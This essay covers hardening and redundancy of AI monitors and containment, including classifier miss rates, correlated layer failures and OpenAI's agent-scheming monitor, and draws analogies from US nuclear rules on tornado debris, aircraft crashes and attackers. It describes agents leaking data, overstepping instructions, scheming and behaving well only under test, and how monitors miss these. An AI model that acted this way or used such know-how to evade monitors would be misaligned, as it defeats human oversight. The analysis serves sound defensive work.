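# Hardening and Redundancy of AI Monitoring and Containment Against Rare Attacks

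## What monitors and containment layers do, and how they fail

Companies that build advanced AI models add monitors and containment layers because a model may misbehave or a user may try to misuse it. A monitor inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs, internal activity or actions, and flags or blocks the dangerous ones. A containment layer, such as an isolated machine or a network filter, limits what the system can reach or change. Either can fail by accident, or because a person or the AI system itself is trying to get past it. So for each one, the developer has to decide whether to harden it against attack, back it up with another component that can do the same job, or leave it unprotected because the attack that would defeat it seems too unlikely. Nuclear regulators were writing rules about the same decision in the 1960s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

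### An agent in an isolated machine

A company might assign an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by running commands, to repair a program. The agent works on a machine isolated from the company's other systems, so that a destructive command ruins only that machine. The repair needs outside software, so the machine keeps one network connection, with a filter that allows traffic only to approved addresses. A classifier checks each command before it runs and blocks those it rates as dangerous. A log records every command. When the classifier raises an alarm, an on-call engineer gets a message and can shut the agent down.

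Only some of these five protections work against any particular danger. Suppose the agent tries to send customer records to an outsider. The isolation does nothing on the one connection it leaves open, so only the filter and the classifier protect against this there. The log doesn't stop anything. The engineer hears of the problem only if the classifier raises an alarm, so the engineer will also miss anything the classifier misses.

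Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent whose riskier commands must pass a classifier before they run. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to step in. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and alerts staff, according to IT Brief UK. This helps staff find out what happened, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible command. Developers can also monitor the hardware, the user's inputs, and the model's internal computations, written reasoning and outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

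Two numbers describe how well such a component works. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags. Both depend on the cases it is given. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran 174 text-matching rules over collections of agent commands. Although nobody was attacking the rules, they missed 6.1% of the dangerous commands in one collection and 52.9% in another, which covered kinds of cloud and database work that the rules did not target.

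### Hardening, redundancy and diversity

Hardening means changing a component so that it keeps working under attack. To harden its classifier, Anthropic removed the agent's own explanations from the input, so that a persuasive excuse could not sway the verdict. It also brought in an outside firm, Apollo Research, to attack the classifier with synthetic dangerous actions, and then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's report on its own product, states that on attacks the company never had access to, the hardened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over all the attacks in the exercise, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

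Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same protective job. The oldest formal test for it is the single-failure criterion, which requires that no single component's failure defeats the protective function. The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, from the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, add the important condition that several failures resulting from one occurrence count as a single failure.

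To apply the test to the agent, we remove the network filter and check whether the customer records can still leave. If the classifier still blocks the command, the pair passes. But if the filter and the classifier both take their list of approved addresses from the same file, one wrong entry in that file lets the records past both. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail through one shared cause. Under the Commission's wording it is a single failure, so the pair does not pass.

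The wording helps designers only if they have noticed the shared file. The Commission listed systematic, simultaneous failures of redundant parts among the matters for which it had not yet worked out specific requirements. *Item C-13*, from the Commission's successor, the NRC, covers multiple failures whose probabilities and consequences the single-failure criterion cannot predict, for example when a plant uses the same sensors for ordinary control and emergency protection. The criterion is also a yes-or-no test, so two components can pass it and still fail together far too often.

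The usual remedy is diversity, which means making redundant components differ so that they are less likely to fail together. The glossary of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, gives different working principles, design teams and manufacturers as examples. An obvious worry with AI safeguards is that they may share a model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if the same generative model writes a piece of software, defends it and tests it, a blind spot at the first stage will survive the later ones. Components that look quite different can still share the weakness that matters, so it makes sense to measure how often they fail together.

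### How much a second layer is worth

The case for stacking layers is usually a multiplication. If one layer misses 1% of attacks and another also misses 1%, the two together miss 1% of 1%. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, that holds only if the layers fail independently. The general formula for two layers that receive the same input, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to the safeguards around a language model, has a second term:

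$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two layers' miss rates, and $r$ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero when the layers miss independently and positive when they tend to miss the same inputs. The formula is exact and follows from the definition of correlation. If we score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, the chance that both layers miss is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of their scores, which is $r$ times the product of their standard deviations.

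If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, both layers miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of attacks. If $r$ is 0.1, which most people would call a weak correlation, the second term adds 0.1 × 0.0099, and the total rises to about 0.11%, about eleven times as much. Among the attacks that the first layer misses, the second layer then misses 10.9% instead of 1%.

The effect grows as the layers improve, because the product shrinks with the square of the miss rate while the second term shrinks only in proportion to it:

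| Each layer misses | Both miss, $r = 0$ | Both miss, $r = 0.1$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 101 |

Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. Yang gave 560 dangerous agent actions to several language models acting as judges. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions both missed the same 5.2%, where independence would predict 1.1%; by the formula, $r$ is about 0.43. Combining different working principles helped here. The text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and one judge both missed only 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. However, the test used fixed lists of actions, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. A high $r$ also doesn't prove that the judges share a defect, since some actions are hard for any judge. Yang could attribute 32%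 to 62% of the judges' coupling to difficulty, depending on the method and the definition of a miss.

The formula assumes that both layers receive the same input, but in a real pipeline the first layer may alter what the second receives. Also, $r$ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal, so a small value can mislead. For example, in one experiment Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Of the 116 that the classifier allowed, the testers stopped only 6, so 110 got past both, yet $r$ was only about 0.09.

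This looks close to independence, but with miss rates as far apart as 86% and 11%, $r$ could not have exceeded about 0.14. The testers did worse on the commands where a second layer was needed, blocking 5% of those that the classifier missed and 15% of those that it also blocked. Adding a person to the classifier would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110. This evidence is limited because it rests on only six extra catches, the testers were not guarding their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing permission requests with its classifier.

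### The price in false alarms

Extra layers also block harmless work, and how much depends on who has the power to block. If any layer may block on its own, false alarms add up. Two independent layers that each stop 1% of harmless commands stop almost 2% between them, and ten such layers stop nearly 10%. If all the layers must agree before anything is blocked, false alarms become very rare, but now the misses add up, and two layers that each miss 1% of attacks miss almost 2% together. (Where the layers tend to err on the same cases, both totals come out somewhat lower.)

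Anthropic blocks a command only if two stages both flag it. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the commands the first has flagged. The first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% on employees' ordinary commands, and adding the second reduced it to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17% on real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions (though there were only 52 of these), and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

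This partly trades safety for convenience, but false alarms can also cause misses when a person has to deal with them. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests. A monitor that sends an engineer a long run of harmless cases may therefore make the engineer, who is the next layer, less likely to catch a dangerous one. The two-layer formula doesn't account for this effect because it takes both miss rates as given.

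### Two meanings of "rare"

People usually justify leaving a component unprotected by claiming that the attack is rare. That can mean that few people attempt it or that few attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one works. An attack that works once in a million attempts and is tried 100 million times has 100 expected successes. An attack that works one time in ten but is tried only 100 times has 10, even though each attempt is 100,000 times more likely to succeed.

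AI systems can face a very large number of attempts, because they handle so much traffic and attackers can often try again easily. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts get past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of just under 7% per attempt would produce that figure.

Engineers sometimes use a probabilistic screen to decide which hazards need no further protection. The screen excludes a hazard when its estimated frequency, or its frequency and consequence together, falls below a set limit. This method was designed for random hazards such as tornadoes, whose frequency does not depend on how the target is protected. An adaptive attacker learns about the defence and chooses attacks accordingly, so an attack that was excluded as rare can become common.

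The screen also needs a frequency, which is hard to obtain, as OpenAI's internal monitor shows. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* relays the company's figures for roughly five months of operation: tens of millions of agent sessions, about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity (many of them from the company's own deliberate tests) and none at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for dangers such as an agent coherently scheming against its operators. OpenAI would record zero alerts at that level if no agent had schemed, or if some had and the monitor had missed them. To tell these cases apart, the company needs to know how often the monitor misses scheming, which it cannot measure from ordinary traffic because nobody knows which of the unflagged sessions were dangerous.

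Tests with known answers are the natural substitute, but they have a weakness when the danger comes from the model rather than an outsider. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that behaves well only during tests will make the hazard look rare to the people deciding whether to protect against it.

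## Nuclear plant equipment left unprotected against tornado debris

Since the 1980s, operators of US nuclear plants have used estimates of how often tornadoes strike a site to justify leaving some safety equipment without a barrier. Engineers can base these estimates on decades of weather records, which are a firmer basis for screening out risks by probability than an AI model's behaviour in tests.

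The starting point is General Design Criterion 2, which belongs to the same set of criteria as the single-failure requirement and contains no probability limit. It requires equipment important to safety to withstand earthquakes, tornadoes, floods and similar events and still do its job. Designers must consider the worst events in the area's history and add a margin because the record is limited. They must also consider the importance of each safety function, a clause that later let operators argue that some parts need no barrier.

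### Parts that stick out of the concrete

Nuclear engineers use the term "tornado missiles" for loose objects that a tornado picks up and throws. Under current US guidance, designers plan for a 4,000-pound car, a 15-foot steel pipe and a one-inch steel ball that could get through an opening. According to the NRC's *Evaluation of Natural Hazards other than Seismic and Flooding*, the car would travel at 93 miles per hour in the region with the most violent tornadoes. Plants normally harden against such debris by putting equipment inside reinforced concrete buildings or behind barriers.

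But some parts have to reach the open air. An emergency diesel generator, which supplies power when the grid fails, releases its exhaust through a pipe that sticks out of the building. Debris that crushes the pipe can stop the engine, however thick the building's walls are. NRC inspectors cited several plants for exposed parts, including vent pipes for diesel exhausts, fuel tanks, and exhaust pipes on backup cooling systems. In June 2015, the NRC sent all reactor operators a notice reminding them to follow their licences on tornado protection (NRC, 2015).

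Some of these gaps dated from the original design. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Tornado Missile Risk Evaluator (TMRE) Industry Guidance Document* (2017) traces much of the confusion to old licences that described tornado protection only in general terms. Other gaps came later. Keene (2015), writing for the NRC in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Issue Summary 2015-XX*, explained that a modification at the Surry plant in Virginia conflicted with the plant's safety report from the day workers installed it.

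### TORMIS and TMRE

Operators have two main tools for estimating the risk of leaving such a part exposed. One is TORMIS, a computer program from the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body. It simulates debris flying around a plant in many randomly drawn tornadoes and counts how often the debris damages exposed equipment. The NRC approved it in 1983.

The approval changed how much credit a plant could get for redundancy. One tornado can throw debris at two unshielded pumps even if they are at opposite ends of a site. From April 1978 the NRC did not accept distance alone as protection, except at plants whose licences already relied on it. Keene explained that an operator could use TORMIS to calculate the risk and perhaps show that the distance was enough.

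In 2017, the Nuclear Energy Institute published a simpler method, the Tornado Missile Risk Evaluator (TMRE). It uses generic hit rates from simulations that the Electric Power Research Institute published in 1978, so the operator does not have to run new simulations. The operator then enters the results into the plant's existing risk model to find how much the exposed parts add to the frequency of core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel). The Nuclear Energy Institute estimated that a plant could complete the evaluation in 400 to 700 person-hours.

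### The four factors

For one exposed part and one class of tornado, the calculation amounts to a product:

$$\text{added core-damage frequency} = f \times P(\text{hit}) \times P(\text{disabled}\mid\text{hit}) \times \Delta P(\text{core damage})$$

The first factor, $f$, is how often a tornado of that strength strikes the site. A federal study of tornado records gives three wind speeds for each nuclear site, which tornadoes there exceed on average once every 100,000 years, once every million years and once every 10 million years. The operator plots these three points and fits a line through them to get a frequency curve for all wind speeds of interest. TMRE divides tornadoes into five classes by wind speed. The frequency of each class is the frequency of winds above its lower limit minus the frequency of winds above its upper limit.

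To find the chance of a hit, staff walk around the site and count every object within 2,500 feet that could fly, including the contents and wreckage of buildings that would collapse. The operator takes this count or 240,000, whichever is larger, and multiplies it by the part's exposed area and by the generic hit rate, which is the chance that one object hits one square foot in one tornado. The product is the average number of hits, $\lambda$, which for small values nearly equals the chance of at least one hit, $1-e^{-\lambda}$. For parts more than 30 feet up, the hit rate is 0.43 times the rate near the ground, because the simulations showed fewer hits there.

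For the third factor, operators using TMRE make the cautious assumption that any hit disables an ordinary part. For sturdier parts, they count only the share of objects that could do serious damage. This share ranges from 1% for a reinforced concrete roof at least eight inches thick to 55% for a wide, thin-walled steel pipe.

The fourth factor is the extra chance of core damage once the part has stopped working, which depends on the backups. The operator runs the plant's risk model twice, once with every required barrier in place (the compliant case) and once with the exposed parts able to fail at the rates just calculated (the degraded case). In both runs, the operator assumes that the tornado has cut off grid power and that nobody restores it, and doesn't count on staff completing tasks outside the hardened buildings within the first hour. The difference between the two results is the risk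 of leaving the parts unprotected.

#### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a plant has a steel exhaust pipe with 100 square feet exposed to debris. Tornadoes with winds above one speed strike the site ten times in a million years, and those with winds above a higher speed strike once, so tornadoes between the two speeds strike nine times. Each of 240,000 objects has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting any given square foot.

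| Factor | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| A tornado in this class strikes the site | 0.000009 a year |
| Debris hits the pipe (240,000 × 100 × 0.000000001) | 0.024 |
| The hit disables the pipe | 0.55 |
| Added chance of core damage without the pump it serves | 0.01 |
| **Added core-damage frequency** | **about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ a year** |

This is about once in 840 million years. A full analysis would repeat the calculation for the other tornado classes and every other exposed part, then account for combinations of failures.

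The result is low largely because of the backups. If no other pump could take over, the last factor would be close to 1 and the total would rise to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Nine such pipes would then add more than one in a million a year, the usual limit for a very small increase in risk.

### The numerical limits

US regulators and standards bodies set limits on several different quantities:

| What the limit applies to | Limit per year | Document |
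|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a tornado strike stronger than the one a plant must withstand | 1 in 10 million | NRC Regulatory Guide 1.76 |
| Core-damage frequency from a natural hazard that a risk model may leave out, on a cautious estimate | 1 in a million | 2009 risk-assessment standard of the American mechanical and nuclear engineering societies |
| "Very small" increase in core-damage frequency | 1 in a million | NRC Regulatory Guide 1.174 |
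| "Very small" increase in the frequency of a large, early release of radioactivity | 1 in 10 million | NRC Regulatory Guide 1.174 |

The engineering societies' standard also lets analysts leave out a hazard if events as severe as the plant's design limit occur less than once in 100,000 years and would cause core damage less than one time in ten. Multiplying these two limits gives one in a million per year again.

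The first limit determines how strong a barrier has to be, and the others help decide whether a missing barrier or neglected hazard matters. For TORMIS studies, the NRC has usually applied a limit of one in a million a year to the combined frequency of damage to all exposed parts. TMRE applies the same number to core damage. This is a looser test, because debris can destroy a part without damaging the core if the backups work. When Duke Energy applied to use TMRE at one of its plants, the NRC pointed out that the two kinds of limit are not directly comparable and asked how the equipment would still meet the design rule.

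### The Shearon Harris amendment

That plant was Shearon Harris in North Carolina. After the 2015 notice, Duke's staff inspected it and found 17 groups of parts that lacked the tornado protection its licence required. These included the exhaust pipe of a steam-driven cooling pump, roof vents on the diesel generator building, fuel lines for the diesel generators, electrical conduits, and vent stacks for the main steam valves. The NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 1* (2019), a licence amendment with the regulator's safety evaluation, allowed Duke to leave the parts as they were.

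The plant's core-damage frequency from tornadoes, as estimated with TMRE, was 5.23 × 10⁻⁷ a year with all the required barriers in place and 5.46 × 10⁻⁷ with the parts exposed. The increase of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ a year amounts to about one additional core-damage event every 43 million years. The frequency of a large early release rose by a tenth as much. Each increase was about 1/43 of its limit for a very small change.

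A difference this small can be misleading, because a cautious assumption may hide the effect of a missing barrier. If the model assumes that a pump fails in every tornado, exposing the pump's power cable appears to add no risk. Duke tested for this by setting the compliant plant's risk to zero, which counted the whole 5.46 × 10⁻⁷ as an increase. That was more than 20 times the reported figure but still under one in a million. Doubling the number of loose objects, to allow for construction work, did not take the result over the limit either.

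The NRC also assessed the risk of common-cause failure, since one tornado can hit several of the exposed parts. These included fuel return lines for both sets of emergency diesel equipment, so a single tornado could affect both. Duke had explained in its application that the exposed parts were spread around the site. It also cited a separate diesel, used to keep cooling water flowing to pump seals, which stood below ground level between reinforced concrete walls. Further emergency equipment was stored on and near the site. Duke did not apply the single-failure criterion, arguing that the case did not require it. The NRC accepted that the plant had adequate defences against common-cause failure, partly because the risk model already covered damage to several parts at once.

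The NRC judged that the plant still met the design rule, because the rule lets protection reflect the importance of each function. It approved a change to the plant's licence rather than an exemption from the rule. It also approved TMRE as a method for dealing with similar gaps that Duke might find later.

The NRC's approval lets Duke use the method only where it discovers that protection required by the licence was never there. Duke can't use it to justify removing an existing barrier, leaving one out when it modifies the plant, or making an already exempted part more exposed, for example by lengthening an exhaust pipe. If a future calculation exceeds the limits even after Duke refines the inputs, Duke needs fresh approval. Without these restrictions, operators could keep removing protection until no margin was left.

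### Enforcement, the 2019 memorandum and the cost of concrete

The 2015 notice created a problem for operators because a plant that discovered a missing barrier might have to declare the unprotected equipment inoperable, and its licence could then require a shutdown within a fixed time. The NRC therefore offered temporary relief from enforcement in a memorandum dated the same day as the notice, according to its *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2015). It was still revising the staff guidance on this relief in late 2017, in *Enforcement Discretion for Tornado-Generated Missile Protection Noncompliance, Revision 1* (2017).

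Industry groups had objected to the draft notice, arguing that it would bring little or no safety benefit and that earlier reviews had already settled the matter for older plants. Keene replied that those reviews had not changed the plants' licences, and that the NRC had checked the operators' own studies of external hazards only for reasonableness, without verifying the calculations. Keene also described the Fermi 2 plant in Michigan, whose operator had adopted a TORMIS analysis without requesting the required review. When the operator later applied for approval, it found more components that the analysis should have covered.

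By early 2019 the NRC wanted to close the issue. Nieh (2019), the head of its reactor office, told the regional offices in *Closeout of Low Safety Significant/Low Risk Concerns* that missing tornado protection was typically of very low safety significance. Nieh cited a 2014 calculation that assumed any debris-throwing tornado would destroy all the emergency cooling equipment beyond repair. Even in the worst region, the calculated risk was no more than 4 in 10,000 a year, below the 1 in 1,000 that NRC guidance used to decide whether a plant had to shut down at once.

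This was a good argument for letting plants run while their operators dealt with the problem. It would not have justified leaving parts unprotected permanently, because 4 in 10,000 is 400 times the limit for a very small increase. To justify that, an operator needed to consider the plant's own equipment and layout, as Duke did.

Under Nieh's memorandum, operators did not have to take further regulatory action if the exposed part complied with the existing licence. Otherwise they had to bring the plant back into compliance by modifying it or changing the licence. Nieh added that staff should judge compliance by what people knew when the NRC approved the design, and that the NRC would have to justify any new requirement where a licence was ambiguous. Operators of some plants with vague old licences could therefore leave a part exposed without a TMRE calculation.

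The NRC had approved TMRE for the Vogtle plant in Georgia in January 2019, before Harris, and it also amended the Grand Gulf plant's licence to include it. The industry wanted a shorter process, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (2019) complained that requiring NRC approval for each application diverted staff from more important safety work.

A later industry position paper, *Relationship Between Natural Phenomena Protection Design Features and Operability*, goes further and argues that a missing barrier is a design fault to correct in due course, and that the equipment it should protect remains operable until a tornado disables it. The paper compares the barrier to cooling for a pump room, which may be necessary in July but not in January. The comparison is weak, because operators can prepare for summer heat months in advance but usually have little warning of a tornado. Still, shutting down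 a plant over a risk of this size would be hard to justify.

Published figures for the cost of physical protection are old. The NRC's *Item A-38*, an early-1980s review of whether tornado requirements were too strict, estimated about $2 million a plant for roughly 2,200 cubic yards of reinforced concrete at $900 a cubic yard. This included protection against the wind itself. The estimate is for concrete poured during construction. It does not cover the cost today of shielding an exhaust pipe at a running plant, where workers have to fit the shield around existing equipment and keep the exhaust flowing.

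### How far to trust the estimate

The case for the tornado screen rests partly on frequency curves from a study of tornadoes between 1950 and August 2003. The study pooled reports over large blocks of territory, which made it possible to estimate the risk at a plant that had never been hit. But 53 years of data can't directly show a one-in-10-million-year wind at a given site, so that end of the curve depends on a statistical model as well as observations.

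The debris estimates are less reliable. They come from simulations of two hypothetical plants in which the targets were whole buildings, and TMRE scales the hit rates down to pipes and vents by area. The simulations also gave different hit rates for different tornado regions, for reasons the NRC could not establish, so the Nuclear Energy Institute used the highest regional average for each class of tornado.

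An average can still be too low for a part in an exposed spot, so the method includes a further test. The operator multiplies the most important parts' chances of failure in strong tornadoes by 2.75. If more than 1,100 loose objects lie within 100 feet of a part, the operator calculates a specific multiplier for it. The NRC also found that the averages included a tall containment building whose lower walls were sheltered by neighbouring buildings, which reduced the apparent hit rate for parts near the ground. When Duke removed that building from the averages, the results changed by less than 5%.

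When the industry compared TMRE with more detailed wind-risk models, TMRE usually gave higher failure probabilities, sometimes by orders of magnitude. This is encouraging, but the NRC had not reviewed the technical quality of those models, so the comparison could not settle the matter. The strongest reply to doubts about the inputs is that Harris's estimated added risk would have to be about 43 times too low for the true value to reach the limit.

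Earlier work suggests that errors of that size are possible. The NRC estimated in the early 1980s that tornado debris would cause a core melt about five times in a billion years of reactor operation. The Harris model's estimate for core damage from tornadoes was about 100 times higher, even with every required barrier in place. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the Harris model includes the loss of grid power and many deliberately pessimistic assumptions. But they show how much such estimates can depend on what analysts put into the model.

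Analysts can also misjudge which hazard is worst. The NRC used to assume that tornado debris would be at least as dangerous as hurricane debris, because tornado winds are faster. Later modelling showed that a hurricane's wide band of strong wind can push an object for longer. Under newer guidance, a car in a 235-mile-per-hour hurricane reaches 156 miles per hour, far above the tornado figure. The NRC found that the car speeds used for about two-thirds of plants were below those in its latest tornado or hurricane guidance. It decided that no further regulatory action was necessary after also considering how likely such storms were and how well the plants could respond.

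The screen also benefits from the randomness of tornadoes, whatever the quality of the data. The NRC could publish a list of the exposed parts at Harris without affecting the calculation. In the illustrative example, the first two factors together reduce the risk by a factor of more than four million, but a person who could choose the time and the target would remove both.

A concrete wall that stops tornado debris also protects against other dangers. The NRC noted that it had not set specific requirements for some of these, including small aircraft crashes and physical attacks, because it relied on tornado protection as an "umbrella" against them. TMRE counts only what the wall does in a tornado, so an operator who leaves the wall out may lose protection against the other dangers without the result showing it.

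The argument also depends on backups that the same storm would not disable. TMRE treats parts close together as a single target. The analyst draws an imaginary box around them and assumes that any object entering the box disables everything inside. The NRC accepted this as a cautious way to account for common-cause failure. It also allowed analysts to treat neighbouring parts separately if they could justify it, so the result depends partly on engineering judgement.

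Finally, many small exemptions could add up to a large risk. The NRC guards against this mainly by applying the one-in-a-million limit to all the exposed parts together, not to each pipe separately. Duke at first left three small openings out of its analysis because of their size, but it included them after the NRC questioned the practice.

Parts left exposed under the first analysis must also stay on the list in later analyses, unless Duke protects them or shows that they met the requirements after all. The industry guidance had told operators only that they might need to consider this accumulated risk in other decisions, but the NRC concluded that Duke did need to. An operator claiming a very small increase still doesn't have to report the plant's total core-damage frequency. Several small increases from different kinds of hazard could therefore each pass separately, and the check on their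 total depends largely on the operator keeping good records.

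## Aircraft crashes and deliberate attacks in nuclear regulation

US nuclear regulation treats accidental and deliberate aircraft crashes into reactors differently. Licence applicants may leave accidental crashes out of a plant's design if they are rare enough, by reasoning similar to that used for tornado debris. But anyone designing a new reactor must assume that a large airliner hits it deliberately, however unlikely that may be. Although the damage could be identical in both cases, weak defences don't make an accidental crash more likely, while an attacker might choose a plant because one of its walls is thin.

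### Screening out accidental crashes

The NRC's *Aircraft Hazards* (2010) is a chapter of the handbook its staff use to review licence applications. It sets a limit of about one in 10 million a year on the probability of a crash that would expose the public to more radiation than the siting rules allow.

A site passes without any calculation if it is far enough from air traffic. It must be at least two miles from the edge of any airway, holding pattern or approach path, and at least five miles from military training routes, though busy routes and practice bombing need closer review. An airport five to ten miles away must have fewer yearly take-offs and landings than 500 times the square of its distance in miles, which allows almost 32,000 at eight miles. Beyond ten miles, the multiplier is 1,000.

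If an airway passes too close, the staff can estimate the yearly chance of a crash into the plant as

$$P = \frac{C \times N \times A}{w}$$

where $C$ is the chance of a crash per mile flown, $N$ is the number of flights a year, $A$ is the effective area of the plant in square miles and $w$ is the width of the airway in miles. Multiplying $C$ by $N$ gives the yearly number of crashes along each mile of the airway. Dividing by $w$ spreads these crashes over the airway's width, and multiplying by $A$ gives the share that hits the plant. The area includes the ground over which a crashing aircraft could skid into a building.

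For commercial aircraft, the NRC has used a value of four crashes per 10 billion miles for $C$. Suppose that an airway ten miles wide carries 20,000 flights a year over a plant with an effective area of 0.02 square miles. The annual crash probability is then 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, or about one crash in 60 million years. This is about a sixth of the limit, even without excluding crashes that do no serious damage.

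The NRC made such an allowance in an estimate for the pools that hold used fuel. It assumed that half of aircraft were large enough to get through six feet of reinforced concrete, that a large one would do so 32% of the time, and that half of the crashes would do enough damage to uncover the fuel. On average, it estimated that a crash would uncover the fuel about three times in a billion years. Estimates ranged from about once in 100 billion years to four times in 100 million years, a factor of roughly 4,500, but even the highest was below once in 10 million years.

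The data behind these calculations are sparser than the formulas suggest. The handbook's crash rates for US airlines near airports date from 1973. They put the chance of a fatal crash at zero between five and eight miles from the end of a runway, but above zero between eight and ten miles. Aircraft can crash seven miles from a runway, so the zeros probably mean that the analysts had few crashes to count. More years of flying could correct this, since accidents will keep happening in roughly the same way even if the figures are published.

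If a site fails the screen, the applicant has to design the plant to withstand a specified aircraft. Military flights are sometimes easier to deal with, because the armed forces have been willing to move training routes away from plants.

### Assuming a deliberate impact

The 2009 rule for deliberate crashes, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft impact assessment*, contains no frequency limit. Designers must assume the impact of a large commercial aircraft of the kind used for long-distance flights in the United States, carrying a typical load of fuel. The NRC specifies the speed and angle of impact, considering what both experienced and inexperienced pilots could manage close to the ground. Designers must show that, with less reliance on operator action, either the reactor core stays cooled or the containment building stays intact, and either the used fuel stays cooled or its pool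 stays intact.

Designers may still use probabilistic methods to calculate what happens after the impact, but not to argue that the impact won't happen. The NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009), which explains the rule, states that the choice of aircraft and scenario "will not be linked to threat assessments". The NRC keeps the detailed figures secret because terrorists could use them.

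An airliner crash severely tests redundancy because one impact can damage equipment in several ways. The assessment has to cover structural failure, shock and vibration, and burning fuel that spreads inside the buildings. Two pumps behind different walls may both survive the collision and then fail in the same fire. In its studies of existing plants, the NRC confirmed that it helps to keep important equipment far apart, divide buildings with strong concrete walls, and use different kinds of power supply.

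The NRC classed a deliberate aircraft impact as "beyond design basis", meaning outside the set of events that a plant must withstand under the ordinary, more conservative requirements. It considered the new rule an improvement on protection that was already adequate, and did not apply it to existing plants. Their operators instead had to plan how to keep fuel cool after a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the site.

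The NRC also left aircraft attacks off the list of threats that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. It reasoned that private guards can't be expected to stop an airliner and that such an attack resembles an act of war, and did not base the decision on the attacks being rare. A 1967 rule, which the NRC's predecessor adopted amid fears that Cuba might strike plants in Florida, relieves private owners of having to defend against enemies of the United States.

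In April 2026, the NRC set the aircraft rule to expire on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it after inviting comments on its costs and benefits (*The Sunset Rule*, 2026). The change followed a presidential order on energy regulation. One reason the NRC gives is that stronger cockpit doors and better airport security have made a deliberate impact "significantly less likely", but it gives no figure for how likely one was before or is now.

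Better aviation security reduces the danger to nuclear plants, along with every other target. But if new plants rely on it instead of on their own walls, a single weakness in aviation security exposes all of them. The NRC also points out that applicants must still assess aircraft hazards when they choose a site. For this it cites the accident handbook, whose formulas use crash rates and the number of flights and have no term for a pilot who aims at the plant. Operators must still plan for large fires and explosions, though this duty mainly concerns what they do afterwards.

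The NRC has a better argument on cost. The 2009 analysis assumed large reactors with heavy containment buildings, which already offered much of the necessary protection. Some of the smaller designs in development may not need such a building to contain accidents, so protecting them against an airliner would cost much more. The NRC concedes that these plants may have less inherent protection from an impact, but says their smaller size and safer designs partly offset this. It has promised a full analysis before it removes the rule.

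### The design basis threat

For armed attack and sabotage, the NRC uses a standard called the design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant's security must be able to defeat with high assurance. According to the NRC, the standard has been part of the regulations since 1979.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* lists the attackers' abilities but not how often they might attack. They are well trained and willing to die, and they know which equipment matters. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs on land or water, and help from an insider who gives them information or disables alarms. They may attack as one group through one entrance or as several groups through several entrances. The list also includes a cyber attack. The NRC keeps the number of attackers secret.

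The NRC did use statistics to set that number. Its staff studied the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of past attacks and, separately, the few known attacks on protected sites. They also consulted intelligence agencies. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes how even a simple count required judgement. Several members of the public wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number who carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US government's terrorism report for that year described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted one act by four teams. Counting the hijackings as a single attack adds one group of 19 to the data, while counting them separately adds four groups of about five.

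The NRC uses the statistics to establish what attackers have been able to do. The statistics do not measure how likely an attack on a given plant is, and the NRC does not use them to exempt weakly defended plants from the requirement. The final standard is the largest force that private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat with the weapons they may legally carry. The NRC acknowledges that this is not the worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine.

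The standard is based on what guards can do, and the risk from attacks that exceed it is unmeasured, so the public doesn't know how much danger remains. In such an attack, the NRC expects the guards to keep fighting with declining success while police and the armed forces respond. About 820 of the 919 comments on the draft rule supported shields of steel beams and cables around plants, or similar barriers, to stop aircraft. The NRC rejected these barriers because it thought existing measures to limit the damage were enough and stopping hostile aircraft was a job for the government. Critics suspected that cost had determined the standard, which the NRC denied.

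### Two entrances

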